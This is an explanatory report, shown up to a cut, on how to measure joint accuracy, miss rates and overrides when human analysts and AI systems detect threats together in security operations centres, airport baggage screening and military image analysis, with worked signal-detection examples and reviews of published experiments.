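# Measuring how well people and AI detect threats together: accuracy, misses, time saved and overrides

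## How people and AI divide threat analysis, and the counts behind every measure

Threat analysis means deciding whether each item under review is a real threat. The item can be an alert from a computer network, the X-ray image of a bag, a suspicious email or an object in an aerial photograph. The answer is "threat" or "harmless", and it determines what action to take, such as an investigation, a search of the bag or sometimes the use of force. Analysts increasingly make these decisions with AI systems that give their own verdicts, so an organisation that wants to know how well it detects threats has to measure how the person and the software perform together, not only how each performs alone.

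Four measures cover most of how well people and AI detect threats together. Joint accuracy is how often the final decision is correct. The miss rate is the share of real threats that the final decision lets through. Time saved is the difference between the analysts' hours with and without the AI. The override rate is how often the person's final decision differs from the AI's verdict. None of these measures means much unless the reader knows which items the person looked at and how many of those were real threats.

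### Three settings

A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organisation's computer systems for intrusions. Detection tools raise alerts, and a first tier of analysts triages them. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) treats triage as a choice between escalating an alert for further investigation and closing it. The main difficulty is the number of alerts. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues obtained four years of alerts from the nine-member SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where a single network monitoring tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. At one minute each, even 24,000 alerts would take 400 hours to review.

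At an airport checkpoint, the item is an X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener searches the image for prohibited items and decides within seconds whether the bag is harmless or needs a secondary search, typically with explosive trace detection and by hand (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019, *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*). Real threats are extremely rare, so airports project stored images of weapons onto the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Together with covert tests, this brings the share of bags with a threat to about 2–4% (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022, *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*). A projected weapon is a seeded item, which is a test item with a known answer placed in the normal work without notice. People tend to miss more threats when threats are rare, and seeding counteracts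 this. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* adds that airports also use the screeners' responses to measure performance.

Military analysts identify targets in imagery and camera feeds. Software for this dates back to at least the 1980s, but SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes the automatic target recognition of the 1980s and 1990s as brittle, easily upset by weather, lighting and terrain. Experiments use simplified versions of the task that participants can learn quickly. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets of the US Military Academy and members of the public used the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants worked with four simulated drones to sort targets into friendly, neutral and enemy. Counting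 hits and misses in a task like that requires merging "friendly" and "neutral" into "harmless", so mistaking one for the other no longer counts as an error.

### Who looks at which items

In the most familiar arrangement, the AI advises on every item and the person still looks at each one. At some checkpoints, detection software marks a suspected knife or gun on the X-ray image and the screener decides. *June 2025 experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025), from the Zürich research centre CASRA, describes an eye-tracking study of how such marks affect the way screeners search. If a screener sees the mark and the image at the same moment, there is no record of what the screener would have decided unaided. Participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* first gave their own identification, then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could confirm or revise, so each of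 those trials records the unaided decision.

Another option is for the AI only to rank the alerts in the queue. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, describe the aim as getting analysts to the most valuable investigations first. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the example of ALERTPRO, which ranks alerts using reinforcement learning. A person is still meant to decide on every alert, but the shift may end before they get through them all. Ndichu and colleagues define an "uninvestigated rate" as the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. A threat among these alerts is missed without anyone having judged it harmless.

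Under auto-closing, the AI closes the alerts it judges benign, and people see only the ones it flags. AACT, another system that *CORTEX* cites, imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. *REFINE* (2026) describes an agent that dismisses false positives and leaves the rest in the human queue. Its stated aim is to maximise accuracy while keeping recall, another name for the hit rate, at exactly 100%. This is stricter than the usual tolerance in production, which Ndichu and colleagues put at under 2% of real threats suppressed. Airports have worked this way with hold baggage for years. According to the manufacturer Smiths Detection, in *Next major advance in checkpoint security*, European standards from 2015 onwards allow operators to see only the images that raise an alarm. Security World Market's *Smiths receives civil aviation approval for AI baggage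 screening* reports a certification that clears the way for the same practice with cabin bags.

Not every use of AI fits one of these arrangements. Huegli and colleagues explain that some checkpoints send every bag with an explosives alarm straight to secondary search, so the screener cannot dismiss the alarm. An AI assistant may also give no verdict. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, analysed 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help reading raw commands and wording their messages, and they made the decisions themselves, so an override rate has no meaning there.

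### Four outcomes and five rates

Whatever the arrangement, each decision ends in one of four cells.

| | The item is a real threat | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision: threat** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Decision: harmless** | Miss | Correct rejection |

Five rates follow from these counts:

- base rate = (hits + misses) / all items
- hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)
- miss rate = misses / (hits + misses), which is 100% minus the hit rate
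- false alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections)
- positive predictive value = hits / (hits + false alarms)

The false alarm rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse. The false alarm rate is the share of all harmless items that were called threats, while the positive predictive value is the share of all items called threats that really were threats. A system can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

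In actual security inspections, a detection model had a higher hit rate than human inspectors but lower overall accuracy. *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* reports the decisions of both on 33,819 images, which an expert then reviewed. The expert judged that 8,627 images deserved a "reject". The model caught 8,288 of them (96%) and the inspectors 7,787 (90%). But the model also rejected 4,952 of the 25,192 harmless images, a false alarm rate of about 20%, while the inspectors rejected 1,224 (5%). Over all images, the model was right on 84% and the inspectors on 94%. The tally lists no image that the inspectors and the model both wrongly cleared. There may have been none, but if the expert overlooked some, both hit rates are too high.

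Before filling in the table, evaluators also have to decide what counts as a threat. Yang and colleagues distinguish true attacks, which compromised a system or did damage, from attempts that failed. They also separate false positives, where the tool misidentified benign activity as an attack, from benign triggers, where an alert correctly matches a rule but the activity has a legitimate business reason. About 0.01% of the alerts in their data belonged to true attacks, at least 27% to failed attempts and 49% to benign triggers. Counting failed attempts as threats therefore raises the base rate from about one in 10,000 to more than one in four. The network alerts could not reveal four of the 11 true attacks that the researchers investigated, so a table that counts only alerts would omit those four.

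The share of flags that are real, called the positive predictive value, depends strongly on the base rate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) traces the arithmetic to Axelsson, who showed that where intrusions are very rare, even an accurate detector's alerts are almost all false. For example, a detector might catch 90% of threats and wrongly flag 5% of harmless items. In a laboratory test where half the items are threats, 95% of its flags are real. If only one item in 10,000 is a threat, the same detector would catch an average of 0.9 threats per 10,000 items and raise 500 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 500 would be real. A positive predictive value from a test set therefore does not apply in a workplace with a different base rate.

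### Sensitivity and criterion

Hit rate and false alarm rate tend to rise and fall together. An analyst who becomes more suspicious catches more threats but also raises more false alarms, and one who calls everything a threat has a rate of 100% for both. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions under uncertainty, has separate measures for how well an analyst can distinguish threats from harmless items and how readily the analyst calls an item a threat.

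In the model, each item gives the observer some amount of evidence. Threats produce more of it on average than harmless items do, but the two ranges overlap, so no cut-off sorts them perfectly. The observer picks a cut-off anyway, the *criterion*, and calls everything above it a threat. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from threats and the average from harmless items, in standard deviations. (Medical researchers use the word "sensitivity" for the plain hit rate, which is a different quantity.) Both d′ and the criterion c follow from the two rates:

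d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the observer does no better than guessing. A c of 0 means the cut-off is halfway between the two averages. If c is positive, the observer requires more evidence than that before calling a threat, and if it is negative, less.

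The right cut-off for escalating an alert depends on the costs of false alarms and misses. Chowdhury and Tanvir propose that an analyst should escalate an alert if the probability that it is malicious is at least the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/11, or about 9%. Most of the escalated alerts may well be harmless, but this policy still costs less on average.

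Sterchi and colleagues deliberately changed the screeners' decision criterion. They gave 31 certified screeners 128 X-ray images, half of which contained a prohibited item. The screeners decided as they would at work for half of the test, and for the other half were told to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. The researchers excluded ten screeners who hardly changed their behaviour. Among the remaining 21, the hit rate for items familiar from training rose from 79% to 90%, the false alarm rate rose from 9% to 25%, and the average time to correctly clear a bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds.

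If d′ captured ability alone, it should have stayed where it was. It fell from 2.25 to 2.01. The standard formula assumes that the evidence from threats varies as much as the evidence from harmless items, whereas prohibited items probably vary more, some being much harder to spot than others. An alternative measure allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

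Here s is the spread of the evidence from harmless items divided by the spread of the evidence from threats. With s at 0.6, d_a hardly changed (2.03 and 2.08). After a second experiment with 124 screeners, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with s at 0.5 alongside d′, but warn that this value may not suit every task. A difference of 0.2 in d′ between two teams of screeners may therefore reflect only a difference in how cautious they are.

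### An invented day's work

This made-up example applies all the measures to the same day's work. That day, 10,000 items arrive and 100 of them are threats, a base rate of 1%. The analyst alone catches 80% of the threats, raises false alarms on 10% of the harmless items and takes 60 seconds per item. The day's items therefore take 166.7 hours, so "the analyst" stands for a team of about 21 people on eight-hour shifts. The AI alone catches 90% of the threats and raises false alarms on 5% of the harmless items. The last column shows a policy of clearing every item without looking at it.

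| | Analyst alone | AI alone | Clear everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| Misses | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 495 | 0 |
| Correct rejections | 8,910 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Share of decisions correct | 89.90% | 94.95% | 99.00% |
| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 15.4% | no flags |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.93 | not defined |
| c | 0.22 | 0.18 | not defined |

In the invented example, doing nothing gives the highest share of correct decisions, 99%, but misses every threat. The same problem arises in an experiment by Huegli and colleagues. Their explosives detector had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%. With explosives in 4.2% of the images, it made 90% correct decisions, which they class as reliable. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been correct on almost 96% of the images.

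The AI in the example raises 585 flags, of which 90 are real threats. It outperforms the analyst because it has higher sensitivity; their criteria are nearly the same. Under auto-closing, the analyst sees only the flagged items, and the other 9,415 close without review, including ten real threats. The example assumes that the analyst upholds 85% of the true flags (the confirm rate) and rejects 80% of the false ones. The 80% is a catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong verdicts that the analyst overturns, measured here over flags only. These figures differ from the analyst's unaided 80% and 90% because the example assumes that people are more willing to call something a threat once the AI has flagged it.

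## Joint accuracy: better than the person, better than the AI, or better than both

To judge a figure for joint accuracy, a reader has to know the measure (share correct, hit rate or d′) and what the team is compared with. The AI *augments* the person if the team does better than the person alone, and there is *synergy* if the team also does better than the AI alone.

Augmentation without synergy is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people advised by the AI 69%. The advice helped, but the AI alone was more accurate. The same experimenters also had people identify birds in photographs, with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People alone were right 81% of the time and people advised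 by the AI 90%, which was better than either alone.

In the hotel experiment, AI help raised people's accuracy from 55% to 69%, but the AI alone scored 73%. Without an AI-alone condition, the result would have looked like a plain success. A study that compares only people with and without AI therefore cannot show synergy, however large the improvement. The AI also has to be tested on the same items as the team. A vendor's accuracy figure from another test set is no substitute, because the share correct changes with the base rate and the hit rate changes with the difficulty of the threats. Where the AI advises on every item, the logs already contain its verdicts, and the evaluator needs only the truth about each item. Finding out what the analysts would have decided unaided is usually harder.

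Augmentation is still worth measuring because, as Vaccaro and colleagues note, law, ethics or safety can rule out using the AI alone.

### What experiments find on average

The 2024 meta-analysis pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each effect size compares two conditions using *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction because small samples exaggerate g. Like d′, g is measured in standard deviations, but it compares performance in two conditions rather than threats with harmless items.

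On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in threat analysis (g = −0.27 for such tasks). In tasks where people created something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19), though not reliably above zero.

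Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. When people outperformed the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at the task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That would fit the bird and hotel review results, but it remains a hypothesis.

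That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. AI agents now compile an update on generative AI and refresh it on a schedule. In its run of 26 October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, with g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. People with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, came with an AI-alone condition, so more than nine in ten comparisons in this literature cannot test for synergy.

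The drop from −0.23 to −0.35 is weak evidence that teams are getting worse. The intervals overlap, the two figures come from almost entirely different studies, and the newer figure shrinks to −0.20 without eight outlying experiments. The comparison is also slightly biased against teams, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, picking whichever scored higher in a small sample overstates the baseline.

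AI helped people more in experiments where it was stronger than they were. Augmentation and synergy were both greater in experiments that divided the work, for instance by giving the person and the AI different sub-tasks. Augmentation was also greater when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no effect of explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as exploratory because they did not correct for the number of comparisons and because such features tend to occur together.

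A security team cannot expect to get the average result, because around 93% of the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling noise. The update covers only generative AI, not simple classifiers or rule-based aids. It is relevant to a language model that triages alerts, but the 2024 analysis is probably the better guide to a detector that marks knives on X-ray images. The pooled "performance" measure includes completion time as well as accuracy, so some of the advantage over people alone may be speed.

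The extraction was also automated. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. An auditing agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. But two models can make the same mistake, and no independent reviewer has yet checked a large sample.

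### The invented team, measure by measure

With the 85% confirm rate and 80% catch rate assumed earlier, the invented team averages 76.5 hits and 99 false alarms a day under auto-closing.

| | Analyst alone | AI alone | Team with auto-closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 90 | 76.5 |
| False alarms | 990 | 495 | 99 |
| Share of decisions correct | 89.9% | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 76.5% |
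| Positive predictive value | 7.5% | 15.4% | 43.6% |
| d′ | 2.12 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| d_a with s at 0.5 | 1.88 | 2.66 | 2.39 |
| c | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.80 |

The team shows clear synergy by share correct but not even augmentation by hit rate, since it catches fewer threats than the analyst did unaided. Both the AI and the analyst now have to flag an item before anyone acts on it, so false alarms drop by 80% compared with the AI alone, and hits drop too. At a base rate of 1%, harmless items largely determine the share correct, so 396 fewer false alarms easily outweigh 13.5 more misses.

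The team distinguishes threats from non-threats slightly better than the AI does (d′ rises from 2.93 to 3.05), but it requires far more evidence before it calls anything a threat (the criterion c rises from about 0.2 to 0.8). Most of the apparent gain in accuracy comes from this extra caution.

Even the small gain in d′ depends on the evidence having the same spread for threats and harmless items. The team scores lower than the AI on d_a (2.39 versus 2.66), which Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting as well, and it still scores lower when s is 0.6.

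A fairer comparison would raise the AI's threshold until its false alarm rate matched the team's, at 1% of harmless items. Under the equal-spread model, the AI would then catch about 73 threats, fewer than the team's 76.5. If evidence from threats varies twice as much as evidence from harmless items, the AI would catch about 83, and the analyst's work would make detection worse. Evaluators who have the AI's raw scores for items with known answers don't need a model for this, because they can move the threshold and count the threats caught.

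### Benchmarks for combining two judges

Signal detection theory provides several benchmarks for how well a team should do given how good its members are, each based on a rule for combining two judges. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) set out seven in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*. The table applies most of them to the analyst and the AI in the example, assuming that both judge all 10,000 items and that their errors are independent.

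| Rule | How the final decision comes about | Team d′ in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | When the two disagree, chance decides | 2.48 |
| Probability matching | The analyst follows the AI on 95% of items, matching its accuracy, and decides alone on the rest | 2.87 |
| Best decides | The better judge decides every time | 2.93 |
| Either one | "Threat" if at least one of them calls it a threat | 3.11 |
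| Both | "Threat" only if both call it a threat | 3.16 |
| Equal weighting | They average their evidence | 3.57 |
| Optimal weighting | They weight their evidence by their own d′ | 3.62 |

For the first five, the calculation starts from hit rates and false alarm rates. Under a coin flip, the team's hit rate is simply the average of the two hit rates. The last two rules require each judge to share how strong the evidence is rather than a bare yes or no. The ideal for two independent judges is

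d′ of the team = √(d′ of the analyst² + d′ of the AI²) = √(2.12² + 2.93²) ≈ 3.62

Auto-closing cannot reach 3.62, because the analyst never sees 9,415 of the items. It works like the "both" rule, but the invented team's 3.05 is a little below that rule's 3.16 because the analyst in the example discriminates less well among flagged items (d′ of 1.88) than among all items (2.12). Something similar could easily happen in practice, because the harmless items that fool the AI may look like threats to a person too. The more errors the person and the AI share, the less they gain from working together, and benchmarks that assume independence are then too high.

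The remaining rule, the contingent criterion, describes an analyst with two cut-offs, a lenient one after a flag and a strict one after a clearance. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions* gives the ideal cut-off when both kinds of error cost the same:

c* = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

Here p is the probability that the item is a threat, given the AI's verdict. In the example, p is 1% without the AI, 15.4% after a flag and about 0.1% after a clearance. The analyst's ideal cut-off is therefore 2.16 without the AI, 0.80 after a flag and 3.22 after a clearance. Weighting misses more heavily lowers all three cut-offs.

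People fall well short of these ideals. Participants in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments judged whether a speckled image was mostly orange or mostly blue, with and without an aid they knew was right 93% of the time. The aid raised their d′ by about half a point in each of three experiments, and optimal weighting would have added roughly another full point. With the aid, participants had hit rates of about 90% and false alarm rates of 8–10%. The aid alone had a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 7%, so participants would have done better to copy it.

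Participants' d′ was closest to the d′ that probability matching predicts. But their criterion shifted towards the aid's verdict much less than that rule predicts, so they probably reached a similar d′ in some other way. Giving them a graded value such as "Orange 2.14" instead of only the colour made no difference.

Bartlett and McCarley then used a task closer to real screening in *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021). Participants looked for a knife in coloured X-ray images, again with a 93%-reliable aid. Three experiments varied the timing of the advice, the certainty about the target and how often knives appeared. Across them, performance came closest to the coin flip, the worst rule considered. In the example, a coin flip would put the team at 2.48, well below the AI's 2.93.

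Better aids alone do not solve this problem. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 participants, found that aided performance fell furthest below the ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. People did not increase their reliance on better aids as much as the aids' quality warranted.

### An X-ray alarm that did better alone

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, directly compared teams of a person and an AI aid with the aid alone. Eighteen graduate students searched simulated subway baggage for knives, guns, scissors and cutters, which appeared in 30% of the images. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, with six students at each level. One version of its alarm had two messages, "Danger" and "Safe". A graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain results.

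With the simple alarm, the team's d′ was about 70% higher than the aid's own at the lowest reliability level, 41% higher at the middle level and 11% higher at the highest. With the graded alarm and a 90%-reliable aid, the students did worse than the aid alone, with an average d′ of 1.87 against 2.56.

The extra messages did carry information. At that level, the aid was set so that two of every nine images marked "Possible safe" contained a prohibited item, compared with one in 57 of those marked "Safe". Zhou suspects that the ambiguous messages caused stress and confusion, and that the students would have done well enough by following a highly reliable aid.

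Six people per group is very few. Zhou puts the students' unaided d′ at roughly 2 but did not measure it, so the experiment can compare the team with the AI but cannot show augmentation. He also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, reasoning that the participant had not understood or followed the instructions. Such a study has to count people who do worse than the aid, so the exclusion makes the teams look more accurate than they were.

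The shrinking gain under the simple alarm fits other work on airport screening. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, concludes from a study with professional screeners that the benefit of an aid depends on its reliability, how well people do unaided, and whether they comply with its alarms.

### Confidence that tells right from wrong

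To beat an AI that is as good as they are, people have to know when it is wrong. The AI's confidence can help if it is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this *metacognitive sensitivity* and measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the confidence is uninformative, and a value of 1 means it separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly.

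An AI's confidence can be perfectly calibrated without helping people decide which answers to override. For example, an AI that is right 66% of the time and reports 66% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

In the experiment, 110 people watched moving dots and named the most frequent of four colours. They gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could change theirs. Each person worked with one of five AIs.

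| AI's accuracy | Metacognitive sensitivity | People before advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

When the AI's confidence was uninformative, people using it were about as accurate as the AI alone. When its confidence was highly informative, they beat it by 12 points, although the AI's own accuracy was no higher. People reached the same 78% accuracy with the weakest AI, which was no more accurate than they were on their own, as with the best one.

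Arithmetic shows why. Suppose the AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, and people's errors were independent of the AI's. People could then accept the AI's correct answers, 66% of the total, and answer the other 34% themselves. If they got 53% of those right, joint accuracy would be 84%. For the weaker AI, the same calculation gives 55% plus 57% of the remaining 45%, or 81%.

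This seems to conflict with the experiments by Bartlett and McCarley and by Zhou, in which graded alarms failed to help or even did harm. One possible reason is that Li and Steyvers displayed the AI's confidence on the same 0-to-100 scale that people used to rate their own, which is easier to use than a bare "2.14". Their participants also learned the right answer after every trial, which most threat analysts do not. The result is a good reason to test an AI's confidence ratings before buying the AI, but it gives weaker support for expecting 12 points of synergy at work.

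### When the product is an assessment

Intelligence analysts often deliver a written account or a probability instead of a yes or no. Evaluators can score a probability once they know what happened, although it has no hit rate. A common method, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it did not, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if it happened. Lower averages are better, and they reflect both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

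*Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) lists several possible causes of a poor score. Readers may fail to take in the information on the screen, fail to update their beliefs correctly or choose the wrong action given their beliefs. They may also misunderstand the task or its scoring. Improving the AI's display addresses only the failure to take in information.

The correct answer is often unknown, so evaluators use experts' answers as the standard. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited 30 active-duty soldiers and analysed results from 29. The soldiers had half an hour to brief a commander on the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI search that answered questions, automatic summaries and automatic tagging of names, places and dates.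 The other 15 had a keyword search. Seven experienced analysts did the same task without AI or a time limit, taking an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes, and the soldiers' answers were judged against theirs.

The group with AI scored higher overall. Its advantage was clear on questions with short factual answers but disappeared on questions that required an argument. Participants also rated how likely claims were on NATO's five-step scale, from very unlikely to very likely. The ratings of those with AI were closer to the experts' ratings, but they were no more confident than participants without AI. On two trick questions, whose correct answers were "none" and "nothing", the AI search produced wrong answers because it always returned a passage that seemed to fit.

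"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with seven experts. If the experts were wrong, participants lost points for being right, and nobody could score above the experts' level. Nitzl and colleagues also had no AI-alone condition, so their result shows only augmentation, meaning that people did better with the AI than without it, in one scenario and with small groups.

### Why the AI alone needs measuring again

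The AI-alone baseline goes out of date with every new model. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), in *SIR-Bench*, tested an agent from Amazon Web Services that investigates cloud security alerts by itself. On 794 test cases, built by replaying variations of 129 real incident patterns, it recognised 97.1% of real incidents and dismissed 73.4% of false alarms. (The dismissal rates listed for the four attack types average out at about 69%, so the second figure is less certain.)

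For comparison, they put experienced analysts at 85–90% and 70–80%. On these numbers, d′ is about 2.5 for the agent and 1.6 to 2.1 for the analysts, so a team that improved on its analysts might well still do worse than the agent alone. But the human figures come from unspecified "SOC operational data". No analyst worked through the benchmark, and real alerts differ from replayed ones in difficulty and in how many are genuine. The comparison is too weak to support a decision to remove the analysts.

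The test's mix of cases also matters, because about 60% of them were real incidents. In the invented day's work, only 1% are, so an agent with the same detection and false-alarm rates would catch 97 of the 100 threats and raise about 2,600 false alarms. Begimher and colleagues leave collaboration between analysts and the agent to future work, so *SIR-Bench* has no team result to compare with the agent's own.

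A model update can improve the team's performance but eliminate its synergy. Suppose an update raises the invented AI's hit rate from 90% to 97%, with false alarms unchanged, and the analyst treats true and false flags as before. The team's hit rate rises from 76.5% to 82.5% and its d′ from 3.05 to 3.26, but the AI's d′ rises from 2.93 to 3.53. A manager who tracks only the team would see the improvement but miss that the team has gone from slightly better than its AI to clearly worse.

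## Miss rate: where missed threats come from and how to count what nobody saw

The team's miss rate is the share of threats that are cleared, whether by the analyst or by the AI alone. The invented team misses an average of 23.5 of the day's 100 threats, or 23.5%. People sometimes report two much smaller figures instead.

| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 23.5 missed threats / 100 threats | 23.5% |
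| Share of closed items that were threats | 10 threats / 9,415 items the AI closed | about 0.1% |
| Share of all items missed | 23.5 missed threats / 10,000 items | about 0.24% |

All three describe the same day correctly, but only the miss rate gives the chance that a threat gets through. The other two also depend on the base rate. If there were 50 threats a day instead of 100, both would fall by about half even if the team caught the same share of threats. Under the policy of clearing everything, both are only 1%, although the miss rate is 100%. The share of closed items that were threats, which statisticians call the false omission rate, is still useful for planning an audit because it determines how many closed items someone has to check to find one threat.

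### Where the misses come from

Of the 23.5 misses, ten are threats that the AI cleared and nobody saw, and 13.5 are true flags that the analyst rejected. Since the team catches a threat only if the AI flags it and the analyst upholds the flag, the two rates multiply:

team hit rate = AI hit rate × confirm rate = 90% × 85% = 76.5%

This rule holds even if the analyst and the AI make similar mistakes, because the confirm rate covers only threats that the AI flagged. It also means the team can never catch a larger share of threats than the AI flags, however good the analysts are. To match the 80% caught unaided, the analyst would have to confirm 89% of the real threats that the AI flags.

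Splitting the misses by source shows where an improvement would help most. Halving the AI's misses would raise the team's hit rate to 80.8%, while halving the analyst's wrong rejections would raise it to 83.3%. Each estimate assumes that the other rate stays the same. However, the extra threats a better AI flags may be less obvious, and the analyst may confirm a smaller share of them, so the confirm rate needs measuring again after an update.

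If people also check the items that the AI cleared, the team's hit rate gains a second term, equal to the AI's miss rate times the share of those missed threats that people find. This term can be large. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) gave airport screeners a simulated explosives detector that marked 48 of 64 bombs, or 75%. The screeners looked at every image and found 90–93% of the bombs, so they must have found at least 60% of those the detector missed. If they had looked only at the marked images, they could have found at most 75% of the bombs.

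The same experiment revealed a kind of miss that the product rule leaves out, in which the AI draws the screener's attention to the wrong place. Some bags contained guns or knives, which the detector did not look for. The researchers tested 112 screeners and analysed the results of 99. Each screener saw 32 false explosives alarms. In one group, all of these alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they all marked a harmless spot in a bag that had a gun or knife elsewhere, and a third group saw half of each. Screeners who saw misplaced marks missed more knives, and the miss rate differed by about 8 percentage points across the groups. At most half of the knives came with a misplaced mark, so if the marks only caused misses in those images, the effect there was at least twice as large.

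The effect was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. Huegli and colleagues suggest that a misplaced mark may lead screeners to stop searching. Prohibited items appeared in 24% of the images, and the researchers expect more harm at a real checkpoint, where such items are far rarer.

Misplaced marks also complicate the counting. If an explosives detector marks a harmless item in a bag that also contains a knife, a table that counts bags would record a correct flag. A screener who sees that there is no bomb and passes the bag has judged the alarm correctly but missed the knife. Huegli and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having screeners click on the threat and counting a hit only if they marked the right object. For checkpoints, they recommend sending every bag with an explosives alarm to secondary search, with screeners still checking all images for threats.

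How many threats an AI dismisses by itself depends heavily on how it investigates. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on a large language model on four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. The agents could search the surrounding logs and had to close or escalate 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. Five common designs missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

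The agents often closed an alert because a search came back empty, although this meant only that one particular search had found nothing. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. In one design, having an agent review its own decisions corrected 16 wrong ones but made 79 right ones wrong. Tsegai and colleagues then built a design in which a separate agent challenges each proposed decision and a third requires stronger evidence for closing an alert than for escalating it. This design missed seven attack alerts, or 3.1%.

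They tested the new design on the same alerts they had used to work out what to fix, so it may do worse elsewhere. Also, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from scans for hidden directories or website weaknesses, and only two came from the intruder gaining administrator rights. Missing both of those would add less than one percentage point to an agent's miss rate, although they may well be the two that matter most. Reporting misses separately for each type of threat avoids this problem, but requires enough threats of each type.

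Two further sources lie outside the example: alerts that analysts never get to, and attacks that raise no alert at all.

### Why routine records contain too few misses

To calculate a miss rate, an evaluator needs to know how many threats were missed. Routine work rarely produces that number because investigators verify only the items that someone escalated. Medical researchers call the resulting error *verification bias*.

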